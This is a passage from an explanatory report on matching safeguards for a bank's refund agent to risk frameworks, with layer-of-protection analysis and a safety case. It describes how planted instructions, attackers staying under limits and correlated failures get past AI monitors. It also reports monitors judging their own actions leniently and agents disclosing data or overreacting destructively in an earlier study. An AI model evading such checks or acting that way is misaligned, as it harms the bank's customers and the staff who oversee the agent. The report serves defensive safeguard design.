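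Two rules that each overlap with a third don't necessarily overlap with each other. The refund rule and a rule on supplier invoices both overlap with the rule on payments above €1,000, but refunds have nothing to do with supplier invoices. Some software vendors' crosswalks connect two standards through a third, so a bank should check whether the links to the third are more than overlaps.

These five relations work best for items of the same kind. Scarfone and colleagues suggest linking a safeguard to a broader goal by recording whether the safeguard is one way of achieving the goal, a necessary part of it or a prerequisite. They also allow for contradictions. For example, deleting all the bank's logs after 90 days would contradict a requirement to keep them for six months.

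### The main catalogues

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, lists 72 outcomes, such as understanding and documenting the legal requirements that apply to an AI system, but doesn't match them to particular risks. A 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, names 12 risks, one of which includes over-reliance on AI, and labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses. NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions in the framework's playbook as they like, so one can infer very little from a supplier's claim to "follow the AI RMF".

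In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) matches all 72 outcomes to controls in his own framework, rating 47 as directly met and 25 as partly met. He usefully gives a confidence level for each match. But he drafted the matches with AI assistance and reviewed them himself the next day, whereas Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits. Organisations can be certified to it. Its annex lists 38 controls, but each organisation must work out which risks they address. Koch, who relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, argues that a company can satisfy such a governance framework even if its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls. The bank should therefore ask a certified supplier for test results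 as well as the certificate.

The Unified Control Framework, from the AI governance company Credo AI, links 42 controls to both risks and legal requirements, so an organisation can use the same control and the same evidence for several laws.

Other catalogues start from attacks. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit MITRE, matches threats against AI systems with security and privacy controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It does this separately for a system's environment, software platform, model and data, and discusses the residual risk. It leaves out fairness, explainability and reliability, so it offers little help with unfair decisions or ordinary mistakes.

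NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI through sets of tailored controls called overlays. The project's page took its current title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The only draft overlay on the page is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) issued in January, with 11 sample controls linked to types of attack. One is impact analysis, which matters because a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and the volume on agents comes last.

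Google lists 24 controls and links 16 of them to specific risks. Nearly all the others apply to every risk. For prompt injection, it lists input checks, output checks, and training and testing against attacks. It links limits on an agent's permissions to "rogue actions" and data disclosure, but not to prompt injection, even though they reduce the damage from a successful injection. A bank that looked up only prompt injection would miss the most reliable safeguard against it, so it should also look up the harms an attack could cause.

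In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners of American banks a framework with 16 components, each describing how AI may affect an established control area such as cybersecurity or internal audit. It mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which the April model risk guidance excludes. The OCC bases the level of risk on the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no requirements for banks.

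| Catalogue | Does it map controls to risks? | Main gap for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | No, but its Generative AI Profile does | Gives outcomes, with few specific mechanisms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, each organisation does this itself | Little on runtime safeguards |
| Unified Control Framework | Yes, and to legal requirements | The bank must still turn broad controls into rules for its agent |
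| SAFE-AI | Yes, for each part of the system | Leaves out fairness, explainability and reliability |
| NIST's overlays | Yes, to types of attack | No volume on agents yet |
| Google's list | Yes, for 16 of 24 controls | Covers only security and privacy |
| OCC's framework | It gives an example of a risk for each component | Sets no requirements |

The bank could use the Generative AI Profile to look for kinds of failure it has missed, and Google's list or SAFE-AI to choose safeguards against attacks.

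### The complete table for the bank agent

None of these catalogues compares AI safeguards with controls from finance, medicine or engineering. If the bank used Scarfone and colleagues' relations to make that comparison, almost every match would be an overlap, which wouldn't distinguish good analogies from poor ones. The table below therefore lists a match as close if the counterpart works in the same way and under the same conditions, partial if an important condition is missing at the bank, and loose if only the general idea is the same.

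| Failure mode | Main safeguard | Control type | Counterpart in a regulated industry | Match | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Compare refunds with card records; stop the agent at four failures in 20 | Detective, then corrective | Safety instrumented system in a chemical plant | Partial: the comparison misses some mistakes | A test batch with four wrong refunds stops the agent |
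| Deliberate misuse | Limit of €300 per customer per month | Preventive | Broker's credit limit for each customer | Close | Test accounts can't exceed €300, however they divide their claims |
| Planted instructions | Refunds only to the original card, plus a filter | Preventive | Safe design and guards in machinery | Close for the card rule, loose for the filter | Hired attackers who know the design can't redirect money |
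| Exceeding authority | Approval when refunds on a purchase exceed €200 | Preventive | Maker-checker in bank payments | Partial: only one human looks | The payment system holds split refunds in a test |
| Decline after a change | Test on 3,000 past claims, then a staged rollout | Preventive | FDA's predetermined change control plan | Partial: the supplier chooses the changes | The validator rejects a version with a hidden defect |
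| Unfair or unexplained decisions | Recheck refused claims from each group; give reasons | Detective | Outcomes analysis and adverse-action notices in lending | Close for the scoring rule, loose for the language model | Reviewers find a bias that an auditor added to test data |
| Over-trust by people | Planted false claims in the approval queue | Detective | Fake weapons in airport X-ray images | Close | Employees catch false claims that an auditor added without telling their managers |
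| Spread between systems | Reject every payment, job and key with the agent's number | Corrective | Kill functionality in algorithmic trading | Partial: cheats in shared records remain | The payment system rejects test orders from the agent and its sub-agents |

A safeguard could fail any of the tests in the last column. A log showing that the filter was on would be weaker evidence, because the filter could run and still miss every attack.

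The table lists only the main safeguard for each failure mode. The €300 limit, for instance, also reduces the damage from planted instructions. Although it closely matches a broker's credit limit, it does little against a customer who makes one small false claim. A close match is a reason to borrow an established control's design and tests, but it doesn't show how much of the failure the control prevents.

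### Where the analogies with regulated industries fail

Engineers can estimate how much of the time a safety valve will be out of order. If a valve fails once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time (0.5 ÷ 50). This estimate holds because the valve doesn't change its behaviour in response to the test.

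If a filter misses 5% of attacks in a test, that rate doesn't predict how often a particular attacker will succeed, because an attacker who finds a wording the filter misses can reuse it until someone fixes the filter.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes attackers who learn an agent's limits and stay just inside them. In its example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 within 30 minutes, each below a $5,000 approval limit, for a total of $24,000. RiskGate, the monitoring system the paper proposes, blocks this with a rule that detects three or more transfers to the same destination. An attacker who knew the rule could stop after two transfers and keep $9,600.

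The best reply to this objection is to rely first on limits that hold whatever the attacker writes, such as a cap on the total. A filter's measured accuracy should have an expiry date, and new attackers should test the filter regularly. RiskGate's automatic adjustments can only tighten thresholds, so an attacker can't gradually train the system to relax them. But an attacker could provoke it into blocking honest customers until a person loosens the thresholds.

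Trading halts are a poor model for stopping an agent for a different reason. Investors can reconsider during a halt, and the market can then reopen with the same shares and rules. A faulty agent doesn't improve while it waits, so a fixed 15-minute pause would only delay its next mistake. Stopping it may also leave refunds half finished. The table therefore compares the bank's stop to a safety instrumented system, where staff look for the cause before they restart the plant. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly recommends verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before it resumes work.

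The medical device analogy assumes that the party responsible for a product also controls changes to it, which isn't true of the bank. The bank instead relies on the contract and the tests it already needs for any new version. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework allows banks to adapt the scope and frequency of their model checks when they rely on third-party or continuously updated models.

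Fixing the model's version number may not prevent every change, since the supplier could also change its own filters or the hardware that runs the model. The bank can look for unannounced changes by comparing individual decisions, as well as the total score, from one nightly test to the next. If the agent normally decides two of 300 past claims differently from the night before, and one night it decides 20 differently, something has probably changed, even if the number of mistakes is the same. Staff can then restrict the agent while they ask the supplier about it. The comparison won't catch a change that affects only kinds of claim missing from the test.

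### What a mapping can't prove

RiskGate illustrates how little a mapping can show on its own. Marín and Chaudhary compare their design with 11 failures from an earlier two-week study in which researchers attacked live agents. The agents got stuck in loops for up to nine days and disclosed 124 email records to unauthorized people.

Marín and Chaudhary rate RiskGate's coverage as high for two of the 11 cases (resource exhaustion and denial of service) and partial for eight. They rate it as low for a case involving collaboration between agents, because RiskGate monitors each agent separately. They leave measuring how well the system works to later research.

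"Partial" coverage could mean a wide range of success rates. Suppose RiskGate always stopped the two failures with high coverage and never stopped the one with low coverage. If it had a 10% chance of stopping each of the eight with partial coverage, it would stop about three of the 11 failures on average (2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8). At 90%, it would stop about nine (2 + 8 × 0.9 = 9.2).

The label also combines measures that act at different times. RiskGate would block an agent's destructive overreaction before it happened. If an attacker impersonated the agent's owner, RiskGate would look for changes in the agent's behaviour after the attacker had got in, when the data might already be gone. It would cover the libellous messages that one agent sent only if the deployer had connected the messaging tool to it.

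Figures shown beside a mapping can also mislead. Marín and Chaudhary match parts of RiskGate to techniques that reduced behavioural drift by 52% to 82% in another researcher's simulations. They state clearly that these figures don't measure RiskGate, but a buyer who saw only the table could easily think they did.

The bank's own ratings of "close" and "partial" are also judgements. The bank can make its table more informative by adding the latest test result to each row, such as "employees caught 52 of 60 planted claims, November 2026", or "untested" where there is none.

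## Checking whether the safeguards are enough together

The bank can match each failure mode to a safeguard and still not know how many failures would get past all of its safeguards. For its most serious risks, it can estimate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), as chemical plants and refineries do.

### Layer of protection analysis

An analyst using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) examines one kind of accident at a time. They estimate how often the starting event happens and how likely each safeguard, or "layer," is to fail when needed (its probability of failure on demand). Multiplying these numbers gives the expected frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares with the rate the company is willing to tolerate.

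Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* gives the example of a distillation column whose pressure control fails about once in ten years. A relief valve fails to open one time in 100, so the column would explode about once in 1,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). The tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years, the course's limit for an accident that kills one person, so the plant needs another layer that fails at most once in 100 demands.

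Plants often fill such a gap with a safety instrumented system, the kind of automatic shutdown described earlier. Engineers grade these systems by safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

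A safeguard counts as a layer only if it meets four conditions:

- It is designed to prevent the accident in question. General staff training doesn't count.
- It works independently of the starting event and of every other layer.
- It is dependable, which Purdue takes to mean that it reduces the risk at least tenfold.
- Someone can test it and check the records.

A layer also includes everything it needs in order to work. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that several companies found their relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but staff had left a shut-off valve next to the relief valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag telling them to keep it open. For the bank, the filter layer includes the filter's server. If messages go through unchecked while the server is down, the bank has to add that time to the filter's misses.

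### The calculation for the bank agent

Suppose that 20 conversations a day contain an attempt to make the agent pay out more than the limit of €300 per customer per month. That makes 7,300 attempts a year. The filter misses 5% of them, the spending rule in the payment system fails in 1% of cases, and the employee who approves refunds above €200 misses 10%. If the three fail independently, the expected number of improper payments is

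7,300 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.37 a year,

or about one every two years and nine months. If the bank's managers tolerate one a year, the safeguards are enough.

But an attempt that gets past the filter probably looks unusually innocent, so the employee may also find it harder to spot. If the employee misses half of these attempts, about 1.8 payments a year get through (7,300 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.50), and the safeguards are no longer enough.

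An ordinary test of the employee could easily overlook this. Someone who missed 50% of the attempts that fool the filter and 8% of all others would miss only about 10% overall. The calculation should use the employee's miss rate on the cases that reach them.

The result also applies only to payments above the limit. If the same attackers asked for €150 each, they would trigger neither the spending rule nor the approval, and the filter alone would let through 365 attempts a year, worth about €55,000. The bank would need a separate calculation for these smaller payments that includes any other rules that apply, such as the cap at the purchase price.

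### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. The bank could have several without noticing:

- The monitor uses the same model as the agent, so a planted instruction that fools one may fool the other.
- The employee reads only the agent's summary of a claim, so a manipulated agent can mislead the person who is supposed to check it.
- The filter and the spending rule read their thresholds from the same settings file, so one bad update can disable both.

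Suppose such an update disables the filter and the spending rule for one day a year. All 20 of that day's attempts reach the employee, who misses 10%, so the bank makes two improper payments, over five times as many as in the rest of the year.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes the general pattern. If a common cause defeats two layers with probability c, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities p and q, the chance that both fail is c + (1 − c) × p × q. In the bank's case, c is 1/365, or 0.27%, while p × q is 0.05%. Separating the settings files would therefore remove most of the risk, while improving the filter would barely help.

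People can also share a cause of failure. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, British regulators reviewed LOPA studies from similar sites. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes one study in which a second operator confirmed the first operator's tank-level reading. The analysts gave each operator an error rate of one in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together tend to rely on each other, and British guidance warns that a second check may not reduce the error rate at all. Bridges and colleagues count a work group only once in any scenario. A second approver from the same refund team may still be worth having, but the bank shouldn't multiply the two approvers' miss rates.

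If layers depend on each other, LOPA's multiplication doesn't work. Analysts then use methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of failures, including shared ones, lead to the accident. Britain's safety regulator warns that LOPA is not well suited to complex systems, where dependent failures are common (HSE, 2016).

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection from combining safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe and tentatively concluded that many share ways of failing. Their analysis was theoretical, but researchers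 have since measured how much failures overlap among safeguards around running systems.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models and found that errors were less correlated when the two models came from different families, but still far from independent. Agreement between two models is therefore not enough to tell whether both are right or both are wrong.

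The most useful measurement for the bank comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search for suspicious patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|
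| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Adding a second AI judge helped much less than multiplying the judges' miss rates would predict. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. Combining the rules with a judge came close to the result expected if they failed independently, but the data were too limited to prove independence. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a technical area they weren't written for, and nobody in the test adapted attacks to get past them.

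Yang also found that a safeguard's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had let through. Miss rates also depend on whether sending a case to a person counts as catching it. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. If the bank's filter sends doubtful payments to the same employee who approves large refunds, the bank can't credit both the filter and the employee for catching them.

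The sources that safeguards read may matter more than the number of safeguards. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested 12 small AI monitors that checked invented supplier payments. Each monitor read one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own file on the supplier, or the supplier's website. When an attack reliably made monitors approve a fraud, it fooled only those that read the affected record. Three frontier models showed the same pattern. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two records was as safe as the best vote-counting rule, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

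Attacks could also make the monitors in that experiment block correct payments, and one such attack defeated the planned worst-case test. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the company's records solved the problem for the attacks tested. The bank could similarly have its monitor read the customer's claim, its payment program read the card record, and its employee also check the merchant's record.

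Models also tend to judge their own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier step in the same conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Tests on prepared examples can miss the effect because it is strongest for actions the model itself has just produced. A bank that uses one model as both agent and monitor should at least run the monitor in a fresh conversation.

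Measuring safeguards one at a time can also make the full system look better than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around two older models. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks got through the full system than expected from the results for each safeguard alone. The full system also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with an expected 60%.

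There is less evidence on combinations of AI and people, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports the same conclusion. The testers rejected about 5% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's filter let through, compared with 13.6% overall. It is therefore reasonable for the bank to assume that its employee does worse on the cases the filter misses, although trained bank staff may perform differently from those testers.

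### Testing the safeguards

The spending rule is the easiest layer to test, because software can send a payment order above the limit every day and confirm that the payment system rejects it. The reliability of the rule depends largely on how often the bank runs this test. Suppose an update silently disables the rule once a year. With monthly tests, the fault would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so the rule would not be working 4.2% of the time. Weekly tests would cut this to about 1%, the figure in the calculation above, and daily tests to 0.14%.

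Repeating the same test order 300 times wouldn't reveal a software fault that affects only other kinds of payment, so the tests should include split refunds, foreign currencies and two claims filed at the same moment.

The bank needs to test the employee on planted claims that the filter has already missed. It could run 400 test attacks through the filter, put the 20 or so that get through into the approval queue, and block payment on all of them. An employee with a true miss rate of 10% would miss six or more only about 1% of the time, so that result would make a 10% rate very unlikely. An employee who misses half of such claims would almost always miss at least six.

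A trial stop should test every step from the bad reading to the employee's response. The bank can feed the monitoring program a false count of 40 refunds in ten minutes, then check that the payment system rejects the agent's orders and that the employee on duty answers the alarm. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies test their equipment but not their staff's response to alarms. Purdue University counts an operator's response as a layer of protection only if the operator has about 20 minutes to act. The bank's agent makes 28 refunds in that time, so an employee's response can't prevent the first of them.

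Outside attackers should then test the complete system on a copy that can't move real money. The bank should hire more than one team, because results depend heavily on the method of attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one automated attacker succeeded against the best safeguard 3% of the time and another succeeded 19% of the time. Like the embedded assessors at AI companies, the teams should be free to report what they couldn't test.

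Even a good outside test can't directly confirm the calculated success rate of one attempt in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, the bank would need about 60,000 attempts, all of them failures, to show that the rate is no higher. Switching off one layer at a time and measuring the rest is more practical. With the spending rule off, one attempt in 200 should succeed if the filter and the employee fail independently, and one in 40 if the employee misses half of what the filter misses.

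Each test record should include the model version that answered. In Yang's study, a supplier answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a different version from the one requested, and in most of those 50, only a field attached to each response revealed the switch.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Critics can fairly object that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks like a measurement. This happens even in industries with decades of data. Chambers and Pearson mention an engineer who didn't know where his company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them. The problem is worse for AI because attackers adapt and models change. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that past failures may not predict future ones as systems become more capable. Carlucci and colleagues reject this kind of calculation altogether for a catastrophic loss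 of control over AI, because such an event has never happened and there is no agreed way to break it into measurable steps.

The bank is in a better position because it can measure each layer on its own traffic. It still shouldn't trust a single figure such as 0.37. It can vary each number over a plausible range, keeping the others fixed, and see how the result changes.

| Input | First estimate | Plausible range | Improper payments a year |
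|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 7,300 | 3,650 to 14,600 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| Filter misses | 5% | 2% to 20% | 0.15 to 1.5 |
| Spending rule fails | 1% | 0.14% to 4.2% | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| Employee misses | 10% | 6% to 50% | 0.22 to 1.8 |

The total is very uncertain. It ranges from one improper payment by the bank in about 160 years, if every input is at the favourable end of its range, to about 61 a year, if every input is at the unfavourable end.

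The ranges can still guide decisions. The employee's miss rate can push the result highest, so it is the most important number to measure. Testing the spending rule daily instead of weekly is cheap and offers the largest improvement. With daily tests, the expected number of improper payments would be about 0.26 a year even if the employee missed half of what reached them. If the filter also missed 20%, the expected number would be about one a year, at the tolerable limit. So the bank can justify daily tests without knowing the exact miss rates.

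This reply is incomplete because a range can be too narrow, and no range includes an unforeseen attack or an undiscovered common cause of failure. The method also takes time, and its originators expected plants to use it for only 1% to 5% of the accident scenarios they identified. The bank should save it for failures that could cost a lot and that several safeguards are supposed to prevent.

### The safety case

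A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's residual risk is acceptable for a particular use. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to write one since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. AI researchers have adapted the idea. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a developer could argue, for example, that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one.

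The bank would rely mainly on outside controls. Its main claim might be that the agent will make fewer than one improper payment above the limit per year, provided there are no more than 7,300 attempts. Four smaller claims would support it:

- The filter misses at most 5% of attacks, according to recent tests by two outside teams.
- The spending rule is broken at most 0.2% of the time, according to the log of daily tests.
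- The employee misses at most half of what the filter misses, according to the planted claims.
- No single fault disables two layers. Engineers have switched off each shared part, such as the settings file or the network, on a test copy and recorded which layers stopped working.

Together, these claims allow 7,300 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.50, or about 0.37 improper payments a year. This matches the first estimate but no longer depends on the employee and the filter failing independently. A reviewer who disagrees can say which of the four claims is wrong and what evidence would settle it.

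People can end up writing a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The bank should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the agent's launch to write a rebuttal to the safety case, and send both documents to the board.

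The argument can also become outdated even if nobody changes the system. Carlucci and colleagues warn that small shortcuts in everyday work can gradually make safeguards less independent. At the bank, a busy employee might start to rely on the agent's summary instead of opening the card record. The approval log records how long each card record was on screen, so managers can treat a falling average as a sign that the third claim may no longer hold. They should then plant new test claims immediately, and lower the agent's spending limit if the employee misses more than half of them.
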